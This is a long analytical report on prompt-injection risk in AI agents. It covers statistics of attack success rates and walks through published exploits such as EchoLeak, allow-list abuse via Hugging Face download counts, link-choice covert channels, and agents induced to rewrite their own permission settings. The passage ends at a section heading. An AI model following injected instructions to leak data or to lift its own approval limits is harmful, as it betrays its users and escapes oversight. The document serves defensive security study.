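Even a precise figure would describe an attack that somebody chose because it worked. The researcher may have discarded 200 emails before finding the one that succeeded 60% of the time. The average attack may succeed far less often, so the figure doesn't show that the assistant falls for 60% of attacks. Similarly, a 0.5% average doesn't mean that an attacker has a 0.5% chance, since the attacker's best attack may succeed far more often than the average one.

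Selection can also inflate the chosen attack's reported success rate. Suppose a researcher writes 20 versions of an email, each with a true success rate of 30%, and tries each version 10 times. There is a 62% chance that at least one version will work six times or more. If the researcher publishes that version with its original score, the exploit will look at least twice as reliable as it is. The researcher can easily correct this by rerunning the chosen attack and reporting only the new trials. The Arena's reruns served this purpose, and Dziemian and colleagues suggest running each attack several times in future.

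### One email, thousands of inboxes

An attacker can also spread the attempts over many targets instead of repeating them on one. If an email goes to 10,000 people who use the same assistant, and the average success rate is 0.1%, the expected number of victims is 10. The likely outcomes depend on how the success rate varies between emails. If every email has a 0.1% chance with each person, about 10 people will lose data whichever email the attacker sends. If one email in a thousand works on nearly everybody and the rest work on nobody, an attacker who picks an email at random will almost always get no victims, but will very occasionally get nearly 10,000.

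The difference matters because attackers don't have to pick at random. Practising on a private account gains them nothing if every email is equally weak. But if one email works on everybody, they can find it by practising, and the expected number of victims rises from 10 to almost 10,000. The Arena results look more like the second case, since attacks that had broken a robust model once usually broke it again. Real users would vary more than the reruns did, because they have different mail and ask for different things, so even a very good attack would miss some of them.

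Sending an attack to many people also makes it easier to notice. A vendor that sees the same strange text in thousands of inboxes can block it, and the attacker then has to find new text that works. How many people lose data before the vendor blocks the attack depends on how quickly it reacts, which attack success rates don't measure.

### When a low average still reduces harm

A low average success rate means protection against attackers who don't select their attacks. Many attackers will copy an attack from a website and send it to whoever they can reach. If the test set resembles what they copy, the average is a good estimate of how often they will succeed, and cutting it from 5% to 0.5% prevents nine in ten of their successes.

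A low rate also helps when the attacker can't practise, as with a company's private agent. If the attacker has only one blind attempt, a rate of 0.5% means a 0.5% chance of success, and the formula isn't needed.

Detection makes a low success rate more valuable. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, gets the attacker caught and shut out with probability d, and otherwise leaves them free to try again. The chance of succeeding before being caught is p / (p + d). If d is 2%, a figure chosen only for illustration, the attacker would succeed 78% of the time at Opus 4.8's July coding rate of 7.03%, and 22% of the time at Opus 5's 0.56%. With no detection, a patient attacker would eventually succeed at either rate, as long as the scenario could be broken, so lowering p would mostly delay the attack. The percentages are rough because the calculation ignores clustering, but it shows why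 a vendor should care about both p and d.

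## Exploit reports: flaws in the channels around the model

Most attack success rates measure how often a model follows injected instructions. Many exploit reports depend on flaws outside the model, such as a web address that a filter wrongly trusts or a settings file that the agent can edit.

### Reaching, obeying and having an effect

The chance that a given attack does harm is the product of three factors, one for each step it has to get through:

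chance of harm = P(reaches the model) × P(model obeys, if reached) × P(effect, if obeyed)

A typical model-level test sets the first and last factors to 1, because it puts the attack directly into the model's input and lets the malicious action succeed in a simulation.

The first factor can depend on a single line of code. GMO Flatt Security examined Claude Code's GitHub Action, which runs the agent automatically in response to events in a GitHub repository. One mode checked that a human user's account had triggered the run, but another did not. An attacker could therefore start the agent on untrusted text, no matter how well the model resisted injections.

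The last factor can matter even more. Suppose three companies use email assistants built on the same model, which obeys 1% of the injected instructions it reads. Each company receives 10,000 malicious emails a year, and its assistant reads half of them. The assistants differ only in how data can leave:

| Email assistant | Malicious emails read | Instructions obeyed | Leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loads images from any website | 5,000 | 50 | 50 |
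| Asks the user before sending data; users wrongly approve 10% of requests | 5,000 | 50 | 5 |
| Can't send data outside the company | 5,000 | 50 | 0 |

A model-level test would give all three assistants the same 1% rate. To get down to five leaks without an approval step, the first company would need a model that followed injected instructions only 0.1% of the time. The third company loses no data, but its staff may get 50 misleading summaries.

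Multiplying averages from separate tests can give the wrong answer, because the attacks that work on the model may also be the ones that work on the user. Suppose half the emails contain instructions that look routine. The model follows 2% of these, and users approve 20% of the resulting requests. The other half look suspicious, so the model never follows them and users would never approve them. The averages are still 1% and 10%, but the second company now has 10 leaks instead of 5.

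Most of the exploits in this section would have failed against a model that never obeyed injected instructions, but a perfect score on a model-level test doesn't show that a model will never obey one.

### EchoLeak: an image that carries data out

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their email, files and Teams chats. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, part of Aim Security, told Microsoft that one email from outside could make Copilot leak this material. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) gives the researchers' account.

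The victim didn't have to open the email or click on anything. When the victim later asked Copilot a question, Copilot could retrieve the attacker's email along with genuine documents. The model then followed the email's instructions and put sensitive information into the web address of an image. The victim's browser tried to load the image, and the request carried the information to the attacker.

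Microsoft had safeguards at several points along this path, and the attack got past all of them. A classifier was supposed to catch injections, but the email read as advice to its human recipient and never mentioned AI. A filter removed outside links and images from Copilot's answers, but it did not catch one way of writing them. The browser would load images only from approved domains, but one of these hosted a Teams service that fetched pages from other sites on request. Copilot would normally have cited the email as a source, but the email included an instruction not to.

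Aim Labs built the exploit in stages. The first version needed the victim to click a link, and a later one needed the victim to have accepted an invitation to the attacker's SharePoint site. The final version used a Teams service and needed neither. The model did much the same thing in every version, so a test of the model alone would have scored them about equally, even though the final version was far more dangerous.

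The victim had to ask Copilot about something close enough to the email's contents for Copilot to retrieve it, so Ravia slightly overstates the case in writing that the attack doesn't rely on specific behaviour by the victim. Aim Labs improved the odds by making one long email cover many workplace topics, but Ravia doesn't report how often the attack worked. Aim sells a product that guards against this kind of attack.

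The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* quotes Microsoft's advisory, which describes the flaw as a command injection that let an unauthorised attacker disclose information over a network. The flaw, CVE-2025-32711, had a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. There was no evidence that criminals had used it, and customers didn't need to take any action. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* dates the finished patch to May 2025, about four months after the flaw was reported.

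A perfect score on a model-level test probably wouldn't have prevented EchoLeak. Microsoft had trained its classifier on known injection techniques, and the email got through because it didn't resemble them. A test set of known techniques would also have lacked attacks like this one. Microsoft's patch stopped the attack without customers changing anything, although Ravia doesn't describe what the company changed.

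A stricter rule about images would have stopped the final version of the attack, whatever the model did. Checkmarx, another security company, points out that Google's Gemini doesn't display images from outside addresses, which blocks the route EchoLeak used. Checkmarx also reports that Microsoft didn't commit to fixing a similar leak in Copilot Chat, because it didn't consider the leak a vulnerability.

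### Trusted domains that an attacker can use

The Teams service is an example of a wider problem with allow-lists, which name the sites a product may contact without asking. A company may list a site because it trusts the owner, but the site may also let strangers publish or collect data.

Claude Code had this flaw until June 2026. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, the agent could fetch any page on Hugging Face without the user's permission. Hugging Face hosts AI models and counts downloads, and anyone can open an account there. An attacker who had got instructions into the agent's input could make it request files from this approved site alone, in a pattern that encoded a secret, and then read the secret from the download counts.

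The database gives the flaw a severity of 6.0, or medium, partly because the attacker first had to get untrusted content into the model's context. The data would have stayed safe if the model had ignored that content. Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 2.1.163 of Claude Code, and the fix closed this route to every injection, including ones that no test contained.

An allow-list can also fail because of a simple programming error. OSV's *GHSA-vhw5-3g5m-8ggf* (2026) describes an earlier Claude Code flaw, since fixed, in which the software checked only the beginning of a web address, so an attacker's address could pass as a trusted one.

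Attackers may be able to steal data even through the vendor's own domain. Security researcher Johann Rehberger's *Claude Pirate* (Embrace The Red, 2025) describes an attack on Claude's code-running environment, which was allowed to contact Anthropic's servers. Those servers accept files from any customer, so an injection could make Claude upload the victim's data to the attacker's account. Oasis Security's *Claude.ai Prompt Injection to Data Exfiltration* describes another attack, which combined several flaws and used the same file service.

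### A gap in Claude's fetch rule

A product can limit the model to specific web addresses instead of approving whole domains. Claude's chat service needs a rule like this because it can remember past conversations and read web pages. An address can contain data, so a malicious page could contain instructions telling Claude to open an address with the user's private details added to the end. Willison (2025) noted that when Anthropic first released the web_fetch tool to developers, it warned them about using the tool with untrusted input and sensitive data together.

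Willison (2026) explains that Anthropic's protection was to let web_fetch open only addresses that the user had typed or that Claude's search tool had returned. An instruction to build a new address and open it would therefore fail even if it persuaded Claude.

In July 2026, Ayush Paul reported a gap in this rule. The tool could also open links found on pages it had already fetched. An attacker could therefore prepare a set of links in advance, and Claude's choice among them would reveal information. Paul's test site presented the choice of links as a login procedure for AI assistants and obtained the user's name, home city and employer.

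A model can leak private data through its choice of links, even when each choice looks harmless. Choosing one of *m* links conveys up to log2(*m*) bits, so *k* choices convey up to *k* × log2(*m*). With 32 links on a page, each choice can carry five bits, enough for one letter, and twenty choices could spell out a short name and a city. A filter that searched each address for private data might find nothing, because the data is in the sequence of choices.

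The leak depended on Claude following instructions from a web page, so a model that never did so would have prevented it. A perfect score on a prompt injection test would have been weaker evidence of safety, since the attack was presented as a login procedure, which doesn't look much like theft. Anthropic fixed the flaw by stopping web_fetch from following links on fetched pages. It paid Paul no bounty, saying it had already found the problem internally.

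The narrower rule probably still allows a small leak. If an attacker controlled several pages in a list of search results, they could learn something from which one Claude opened. But getting those pages into the results is much harder than writing links on one's own site, and each search would offer few choices.

### Settings that the agent can rewrite

Coding agents need to create and edit files. If an agent's permissions are stored in a file it is allowed to edit, an injection can get the agent to change that file and remove the limits on its later actions.

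*The Summer of Johann* (Willison, 2025) summarises one of a series of disclosures that Rehberger published in August 2025. An injection could lead the coding agent Amp to edit the settings of the program it ran in. The new settings could permit further commands and connect new tools, which allowed the attacker to run code on the user's machine. GitHub Copilot had a similar flaw, CVE-2025-53773, which let the agent switch on automatic approval of its own commands.

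In both cases, the approval system could work as designed until the agent changed it. The first successful instruction can therefore raise the chance that every later one has an effect, which makes the third factor in the formula hard to measure. A model-level test might also miss the danger if it looked only for forbidden commands and treated a change to a settings file as ordinary editing.

Rehberger reported that the Amp flaw had been fixed. Without the fix, Amp's model would have had to resist every such injection to give the same protection. The general remedy is to store an agent's permissions where the agent can't write to them, or to require a person to approve any change to them.

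### Black Hat 2026: three coding agents

Repository content creates a vulnerability when a harness treats it as more trustworthy than it is. In August 2026, Elad Meged of Novee Security presented attacks of this kind on Claude Code, Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex at the Black Hat security conference. *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* (Witts, 2026) reports that Meged attacked each agent in its vendor's own repository with the default settings, so the vendors couldn't attribute the flaw to a customer's careless setup. *Black Hat 2026* (Underhill, 2026) adds that an attack could start from a single GitHub issue, a public message that usually reports a bug or requests a feature.

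Meged found three flaws in Claude Code's GitHub Action, the second and third after Anthropic had patched the previous one. The first let a malicious Git command past 23 checks for dangerous commands, because a validator treated part of it as harmless text that Git later treated as the location of a program to run. Anthropic then removed the agent's access to the command line. Meged next got secrets out through commands for reading data, which the harness approved automatically, and finally through Hugging Face download counts.

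The consequences were serious because the agent's working environment held credentials for GitHub and Anthropic's API. Underhill links the whole chain to CVE-2026-54316, but OSV's entry for that number describes only the Hugging Face flaw, so the entry's medium rating doesn't measure the damage the earlier flaws could have done. Microsoft (2026) separately reported that the same GitHub Action could expose secrets while the agent processed untrusted content.

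The Gemini CLI harness was supposed to hide secrets from the commands that the agent ran, but those commands could recover the secrets from the process that had started them. Google gave the problems in Gemini CLI the maximum severity score of 10. Its advisory, reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), describes two more flaws in the harness. In a mode that skips confirmations, it ignored detailed limits on which commands the agent could run. When it ran unattended, it automatically trusted the settings in whatever folder it was given, even one from a stranger.

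The automatic trust in settings is the clearest case of a flaw that a model-level test can't find. Malicious settings could run an attacker's code when the harness loaded them, without the model obeying anything, so even a model with perfect resistance to injection would not have stopped the attack. Strictly speaking, this flaw isn't prompt injection, whereas the flaw in the command limits did depend on an injection.

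Google's fix, in version 0.39.1, requires someone to mark a folder as trusted before an unattended agent loads its settings. The new version also enforces the limits on commands.

The attack on Codex depended on a folder shared by two stages of an automated workflow. In the first stage, an injection could make the agent write instructions to AGENTS.md, a file that tells coding agents how to work in a repository. The second stage, which had greater privileges, loaded the file as trusted guidance. OpenAI separated the stages into isolated jobs and documented the file as an untrusted input.

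The Codex attack would have failed at the first stage if the model had ignored the original GitHub issue. In the second stage, however, the model was following a file it was supposed to follow. A test that supplied the same text as a trusted instruction would have counted following it as correct.

Witts writes that all the vulnerabilities have been patched, while Underhill warns that organisations with similar workflows may still be exposed. Both can be true, because OpenAI changed the workflow in its own repository, but a company that had built a similar two-stage workflow would have to change its own. Anyone who had pinned Gemini CLI to an older version would likewise have to update it themselves.

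A month later, researchers disclosed related flaws in how coding agents handle Git's settings. The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026) lists eight flaws across seven agents, four of them unpatched at publication. A repository received from someone else could make the agent's software run commands. Git reads these settings itself, so training the model better would probably have helped very little.

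### Why the model's resistance still matters

In EchoLeak, the Hugging Face leak, the web_fetch leak, the attack on Amp and the first stage of the Codex attack, the flaw was useful to an attacker only because the model could be manipulated into using it. These cases therefore don't show that vendors should stop working on the model.

A model's refusal can block an exploit even when the channel is open. Embrace The Red reports that, after early success in sending data through Anthropic's servers, Rehberger couldn't get the attack working again for some time because Claude refused the injected instructions. Claude seemed particularly suspicious of an access key in plain text.

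Model training and channel fixes also cover different gaps. Removing Hugging Face from an allow-list blocks only attacks that use that route, however they are worded. Training a model to resist injections works against only some wordings, but it helps on every route, including undiscovered ones. Meged's three successive attacks on Claude Code show why undiscovered routes matter, since each patch left another one open.

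Some agents also need the channel that an attacker wants to use. A sales assistant has to email people outside the company, so its owner can't block outgoing mail. If the model becomes less likely to follow a stranger's instructions, every email it sends becomes safer.

A lower average attack success rate helps most against people who don't select their attacks. If someone has already perfected an injection on a private account, the middle factor may be close to 1, and the harm then depends almost entirely on what the product lets the model do. Rehberger's difficulties fit this, since an attacker who learns that a visible key arouses suspicion can try to disguise it.

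The case for model resistance is therefore strongest when attacks are unselected and the attacker doesn't know of an open channel, and weakest when a skilled attacker knows of one and can keep trying.

### What fixed limits can guarantee

Microsoft (2025) divides defences into probabilistic and deterministic ones. A probabilistic defence, such as a classifier or a warning in the prompt, makes an attack less likely to succeed. A deterministic defence guarantees that a particular attack will fail even if the model behaves badly. Microsoft expects some injections to get past its probabilistic defences and tries to design its products so that those injections do no harm. Detecting every injection deterministically is an unsolved research problem, so the deterministic defences mostly limit what the agent can read and do.

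If the harness has no way to send data to an outside address, no email can make the assistant send any, including an email that nobody has written yet. No attack success rate can establish this. The tester doesn't need a representative sample of attacks, because the result doesn't depend on how the email is worded.

The guarantee holds only if the rule works as intended and covers every route. EchoLeak got past two deterministic defenses, a link filter and a list of approved domains. Both ran as coded, but the code left gaps. Microsoft also warns about covert channels. If an attacker can observe whether an agent calls a certain tool, the agent can reveal one bit by calling it or not. Designers who can't remove such a channel can limit how often an agent uses it. In the web_fetch example, a limit of three choices would have capped the leak at 15 bits, or about three letters.

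Limiting outgoing data also doesn't stop an injection from corrupting data that stays inside the company. Willison describes a July 2026 attack by Håkon Måløy in which hidden instructions in one document led Copilot for Word to alter another. Copilot could also copy the instructions into the second document, which could then infect others. The attack sent nothing outside the company. Microsoft had 144 days to respond before publication, but no mitigation covered the whole class of attack.

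### What the limits cost

Firm limits block useful actions along with harmful ones. Gemini can't display ordinary pictures from outside sites in its answers, and Claude's web_fetch can no longer follow useful links from a page it has read. Google warns in its advisory that its stricter rules for Gemini CLI will stop some automated workflows from loading their settings and may make others fail silently. Finding and repairing these workflows costs companies money.

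Asking the user to approve an action preserves more of the product's usefulness, but it takes time. In Outlook, for example, Copilot can draft an email, but the user has to approve and send it. Microsoft accepts that this makes the product less convenient. The approval rule is fixed, but it stops an attack only if the user notices a problem.

More precise rules may reduce the loss of functionality. Microsoft has developed FIDES, which uses information-flow control to track where data came from and restrict where it may go. An email assistant built this way might let a stranger's message affect a summary but not who receives a confidential file. Microsoft also helped develop design patterns that block injections deterministically, though only in specific scenarios.

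A simpler way to choose a limit is to remove one part of what Willison (2025) calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. EchoLeak needed all three, and removing any one prevents this kind of theft. A research agent can read the whole web if it has no access to the company's files. An assistant can read the files and the web if it can't send anything out, although it can then do little besides write summaries and drafts. An assistant can send mail if it reads only messages from colleagues, but then it can't answer new customers.

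## What a body of exploit reports shows and leaves out

Published exploits are much like a case series in medicine, which describes several patients with the same condition. If a doctor reports 15 people who developed a rash after taking a new drug, other doctors learn that the reaction exists and what it looks like. They don't learn how common it is, because the report leaves out everyone who took the drug and was fine. Similarly, exploit reports show that a prompt injection can work and how, but not how often such attacks succeed, because they usually leave out the failed attempts.

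### The Month of AI Bugs

In August 2025, Johann Rehberger published almost one report a day on flaws in AI agents. Embrace the Red's *Wrap Up* lists 29 posts covering 15 named products from about a dozen vendors, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, GitHub and Amazon.

A few weaknesses recurred across the products. Willison, who summarised the first 15 posts, points out that every attack began by exposing a model to untrusted content. At least five of the 15 products could leak data by loading an image from an address that contained the data. ChatGPT and OpenAI's Codex trusted parts of Microsoft's cloud where anyone can rent space. Claude Code and Amazon Q Developer could leak secrets through DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses. Four products had problems with instructions written in invisible characters.

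The vendors' responses varied. clawdbytes (2026) reports that Microsoft fixed the GitHub Copilot flaw in its regular monthly update for August 2025, released the same day as Rehberger's post. According to daily.dev, Anthropic quickly fixed the DNS flaw by removing the commands involved from the list that Claude Code could run without approval. The makers of Amp also fixed their flaws. But Willison found many flaws that vendors still hadn't fixed when Rehberger published them, despite 90 or 120 days' notice.

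### Three bounties and no advisories

In April 2026, the security engineer Aonan Guan published attacks on three agents that work inside GitHub: Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's own Copilot Agent. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports that two researchers at Johns Hopkins University, Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong, helped with the work.

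In each attack, an outsider put instructions in ordinary GitHub text, such as the title of a proposed change or a comment on a bug report. The agent followed them and posted the project's credentials on GitHub, where the attacker could read them. The Anthropic and Google agents started automatically. Copilot started only when someone assigned it the task, but that person couldn't see the instructions. GitHub had also given Copilot a filter for secrets, a credential scanner and a network firewall, but Guan got past all three.

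The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* reports that Anthropic received Guan's findings in October 2025 and paid $100 in November. GitHub paid $500 the following March, and SecurityWeek reports that Google paid $1,337. None of the three companies published a security advisory or assigned a CVE number, the identifier security teams use to track a flaw. The Next Web points out that automated scanners therefore won't flag older versions, so people using them may never learn that they are exposed.

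Anthropic's silence is hard to justify, because it had rated the flaw 9.4 out of 10 for severity. It did add security considerations to its documentation, but people who had already installed the tool had little reason to reread the documentation.

The severity score doesn't show how many projects were at risk. ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026), a repost of Guan's account, notes that by default GitHub withholds secrets when a proposed change comes from an outside copy of a project. Some projects override this default, but Guan doesn't estimate how many.

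### The reports of July 2026

Several teams published findings in July 2026, and two of them had tested enough products to report a proportion. SC Media's *Shell injection flaw found in 10 of 11 open-source AI agents* (2026) describes a survey by the security company Adversa AI. Many agents check a command's text for danger, but the shell, the program that runs the command, may change that text before running it. A command can therefore pass this check and still delete files. Ten of the 11 agents had this flaw. The other, Continue, blocked every bypass that Adversa AI tried.

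Wiz's *GhostApproval* reports a flaw in all six coding assistants the company tested. The flaw involves symbolic links, which are files that point to other files. A malicious repository can contain a link with an innocent name, so an agent that seems to be editing a harmless file actually changes a sensitive one. The flaw ranged in severity from a fixable interface problem to code running before the user had approved anything.

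Two other reports cover fewer products. Levi's *GitLost* describes an attack on GitHub's Agentic Workflows in which a stranger posts an issue in an organisation's public repository and gets data from its private ones. The AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* describes an attack on Claude Code and Codex that starts when they check someone else's code for security problems.

MemGhost, a research tool, writes emails that plant false memories in a personal agent. An ordinary injection usually ends with the session, but a false memory can influence the agent for weeks. In *Industry Updates*, openmatter reports that MemGhost succeeded in 87.5% of runs against OpenClaw with GPT-5.4, and in 71.4% against an agent built with Anthropic's Claude Code software kit. The researchers trained MemGhost on a copy of the target until its emails worked, so these rates are for a practised attacker, not the average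 malicious email.

The Next Web's *Four teams just broke AI agents four ways in ten days* (2026) overstates how much the memory attack and three other July studies have in common by presenting them as examples of one underlying flaw. One of the studies planted a weakness in a model through its training data, which isn't prompt injection. Another, by PromptArmor, attacked nothing and only surveyed how often connectors changed. At most two of the four studies demonstrated a prompt injection attack, so counting headlines would overstate the number of exploits.

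### What recurs and what comes back

Besides proving that a flaw exists, a series of exploit reports can show that it recurs in products built by different companies, as Guan, Adversa AI and Wiz all found. Notebookcheck (2026) reports that the security company Zenity Labs demonstrated an attack on Perplexity's Comet browser in March 2026, and that by August it had taken over five AI browsers with attacks of the same class. When several companies independently make the same mistake, the cause is probably a shared way of building agents.

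A series of reports can also show that a flaw comes back after a fix. Anthropic had responded to Guan by blocking one command that revealed the credentials. Guan warned in the April post that this left other ways to read them. Two weeks later, on 29 April, Microsoft reported such a way in a closely related product, Claude Code's GitHub Action. Anthropic had isolated the tool that runs commands, but not the tool that reads files, which could still open a file containing the credentials. Anthropic fixed this within six days. The first attack Elad Meged presented in August, on the same GitHub Action, again got past a filter for dangerous commands.

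Reports like these are useful even to people who don't use the products. Someone designing a new coding agent can learn from them that blocking commands one at a time tends to fail, and that file-reading tools need the same isolation as the command line. An attack success rate wouldn't provide that information.

### The attempts that nobody publishes

Exploit reports seldom mention failed attempts, but Microsoft's does. Its researchers first let an AI model explore the GitHub Action from inside a test machine for an hour, without the source code, and it found nothing. They found the flaw after giving the model the code and directing its analysis. One failed hour is very little data, but it suggests that access to the code made the flaw easier to find. Rehberger also stated in a title that testing the coding agent Devin had cost $500.

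Researchers also seldom go back to measure whether a fix worked. Guan told SecurityWeek that the attack on Anthropic's agent still works in principle and would only need new wording. Guan hadn't attempted a full bypass of the fix, so this is a prediction, though what Microsoft found in the related product makes it plausible.

Adversa AI's July figure of 10 flawed agents out of 11 may not hold for agents in general, because the company chose popular tools and less popular ones may be better or worse. Even if it had picked the 11 at random, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all such agents with the flaw would run from 59% to 99.8%. The figure also counts products, not attacks, so a flawed agent whose model almost never follows injected instructions counts the same as one whose model always does.

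Researchers choose their targets for many reasons, including popularity, the size of the bounty and a hunch that the product will break. Embrace the Red's *The Month of AI Bugs* (2025) states that the project focused on coding agents, so it offers little evidence about email assistants. The number of reports about a product is also a poor measure of its security. Rehberger published four posts about Windsurf and one about Claude Code, which may only mean that Windsurf took up more of the month. A product with no reports may be secure, or it may not have been tested.

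An exploit report may also describe a product that has since changed. Vendors often patch a flaw before the researcher publishes, and they keep adding features afterwards. In PromptArmor's survey, 931 of 2,517 connectors (37%) changed within six weeks. These changes could fix an old flaw or introduce a new one, so an exploit report goes out of date just as a vendor's test does.

Many of those who report exploits sell security products. Noma Security, which published GitLost, offers protection for AI agents. SecurityWeek's *AI Coding Tools Tricked Into Hacking Developer Machine via Decades-Old Technique* notes that Google owns Wiz, whose six targets included Google's Antigravity and several of its rivals. The AI Now Institute isn't a security vendor, but it uses its exploit to argue against recent policy initiatives. These interests are a reason for caution about the choice of targets, the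 alarming names and the claims about how many people are at risk. They give little reason to doubt that the exploits work, since the maker of the targeted product can run the attack and check.

### Flaws missing from the record

The selection effects described so far make agents look less secure than they are, because people publish successful attacks and not failed ones. But many real flaws never become public, which has the opposite effect.

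A count of CVE numbers would have missed three attacks that Guan found, even though the vendors had confirmed and paid for them. The public knows about these attacks only because Guan wrote a post. Even when a vendor assigns a CVE number, it may cover only one of several flaws, as with Meged's attacks on Claude Code.

Vendors also find flaws themselves and fix them without an announcement. The public might never have heard of the gap in Claude's web_fetch tool if Ayush Paul hadn't found it too. Criminals have reason to keep their discoveries secret. Bounties are also small. Guan's three payments totaled $1,937 for work that took months to resolve, which is probably too little to attract anyone who needs to make a living from it.

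Ecologists have a method for estimating how many animals they haven't seen, and security teams can apply it to flaws. Suppose two researchers examine a product independently. One finds *a* flaws, the other finds *b*, and *m* of the flaws are on both lists. The estimated total is

total flaws ≈ a × b / m

If one researcher finds 10 flaws, a second finds 8, and 4 of those are the same, the estimated total is 20. Together they have found 14, so about six remain. The true total is probably higher, because some flaws are easier to find than others and both researchers will tend to find the easy ones.

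Researchers sometimes find the same flaw independently, as Rehberger and Elad Beber did in Anthropic's filesystem server, a tool that gives models access to files. Outsiders can't use these overlaps to estimate how many flaws researchers are missing, because they see only the published reports. Vendors also receive the duplicates, so they could make that estimate for the researchers who report to them.

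### How vendors answer

The simplest response is to patch the flaw. Amazon fixed the symbolic link problem in Amazon Q Developer, assigned a CVE number and thanked Wiz. ITPro's *Flaws in some of the most popular AI coding tools* reports that Cursor did much the same. Researchers usually accept these fixes, but they object when a patch stops one version of an attack without removing the cause. Guan made this objection to two of the three vendors. Anthropic had blocked a single command instead of limiting the agent to the few tools a security review needs. Google had added new warnings to Gemini's instructions but let the agent keep all its tools. The criticism of Google seems especially strong, since Nasr and colleagues found that defences of this kind often fail against an attacker who adapts.

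A vendor may also reply that it already knew about the problem. GitHub first closed Guan's report as a known issue that posed no significant risk, and added that it couldn't reproduce the attack. This response is partly reasonable, because a bounty programme that paid for every known problem would waste money on duplicates. Guan then pointed out that Copilot's own code contained a filter meant to hide these credentials. GitHub reopened the report and paid, but still described the problem as a known design limitation and said it was exploring ways to restrict access further. GitHub's prior knowledge was a fair reason to pay less, but it didn't protect customers, who had no way of knowing about the limitation.

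Vendors sometimes argue that an attack is out of scope because it breaks an assumption about how people will use the product. Anthropic told Guan that its security review tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". OpenClaw noted that the MemGhost researchers had skipped the mail isolation it recommends. Such replies are reasonable if most customers follow the recommended set-up. They are less convincing for a tool that reviews other people's code, including code from strangers.

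Anthropic also rejected Wiz's report of a vulnerability, arguing that the user had chosen to trust the folder and had then approved the edit. Wiz replied that the approval meant nothing because the user couldn't see what they were approving. In its test, Claude Code's reasoning identified the real target as a sensitive settings file, but the confirmation message showed only the harmless-looking link. Anthropic is right that opening a stranger's folder is risky, but Wiz has the better argument about the approval, since a confirmation message can protect people only if it shows which file will change. Current versions of Claude Code nevertheless follow the link to its real target.

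Finally, a vendor may accept the risk, openly or by doing nothing. Willison thinks most of the flaws left unfixed by the vendors Rehberger contacted were ones that couldn't be fixed without making the product much less useful. Devin, for example, is meant to run commands and browse the web without supervision, and attackers want those same abilities. Accepting a risk can be sensible if the customer makes the decision. When vendors don't act, Rehberger publishes after the deadline so that users can decide for themselves. A vendor that doesn't respond may have weighed the risk, or may not have read the report.

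### Attacks in the wild

All the exploits so far came from researchers. In 2026, security companies also reported injections planted by people who seemed to intend harm.

Microsoft began its work on Claude Code's GitHub Action after it saw injection attempts in public repositories that used agents from several vendors. In one case, a bug report disguised as a feature request led an agent to add malicious code to a documentation page and propose the change. If anyone had accepted the proposal, the attacker could have stolen site visitors' login sessions. Microsoft believes the attacker was practising on a copy of a well-known project. The injection worked, but Microsoft reports no victims and doesn't say how many attempts it saw.

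*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes two campaigns that the security company Zscaler found on the web. The attackers pushed their pages up the search results and hid instructions where human readers wouldn't see them. One page imitated software documentation and contained instructions for coding agents to buy a $3 licence key with cryptocurrency. The other impersonated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings.

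Zscaler then sent its own agent to the sites, using 26 different models. Four of the models (15%) made the payment. Two others judged the fake DeBank site genuine, but only when they didn't have the real one for comparison. The attacks can therefore work on some current models, but the share of visiting agents that would pay may not be 15%, because people don't use the 26 models equally often and many agents have no access to money. The results also don't include the number of real agents that visited either site.

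Other reports have similar gaps. Automation Switch reports that Microsoft observed 50 distinct attempts to plant false memories in AI assistants, from 31 companies in 14 industries, over 60 days in early 2026. The count doesn't show how many people each attempt reached, which could be one or a million. Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reports that criminals are developing tools for such attacks, which suggests that they expect to make money from them. The Next Web mentions a procurement agent that approved $5 million in fraudulent orders after attackers tampered with its memory. This would be by far the most serious loss described here, but the article doesn't name the company, so it is hard to know how far to trust the story.

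It can also be unclear whether an attack on people who use agents is prompt injection. 404 Media's *Microsoft Hacked to Deliver Malware to Claude and Gemini Users* reports that Microsoft shut down more than 70 of its own GitHub repositories after hackers planted malware in them. According to one group of researchers, the malware would steal credentials when someone opened the code in a tool such as Claude Code or Gemini CLI. The malware put users at risk, but it may have run without a model following any instructions.

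To estimate how often prompt injection harms people, we would need to know how often their agents encounter it:

successful attacks per year = users × attacks each user's agent meets per year × share of attacks that succeed

Suppose two products have a million users each. Attacks on the first succeed 0.1% of the time, but each user's agent encounters 10 a year, so 10,000 succeed. A researcher has published an exploit for the second that works 80% of the time, but criminals have used it on only 50 people, so 40 attacks succeed. The first product has 250 times as many successful attacks, even though its attack success rate is far lower. The order could reverse if the number of attacks on each product were different.

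Vendors' tests and researchers' exploits both provide evidence about the last factor, the share of attacks that succeed, but neither measures the middle one. Vendors could estimate it by counting the injections that their classifiers flag in ordinary use, although they would miss those the classifiers don't recognise, which are the most likely to succeed. Counting victims directly is no easier, because a good attack is hard to detect. A company that finds a stranger using its credentials may never trace the theft to a comment that its coding agent read months earlier.

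## One product under both kinds of test: Claude Code and Claude in Chrome in 2026

Attack success rates and working exploits usually concern different products or versions, so it is hard to tell why they conflict. Claude Code is an exception. On 7 August 2026, Anthropic published a test of Claude Code in which all 720 attacks on Claude Opus 5 failed. By the end of the month, two researchers had independently got Opus 5 to run an attacker's code in Claude Code, each in more than half of their trials and with the same kind of safeguards on.

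### What auto mode does

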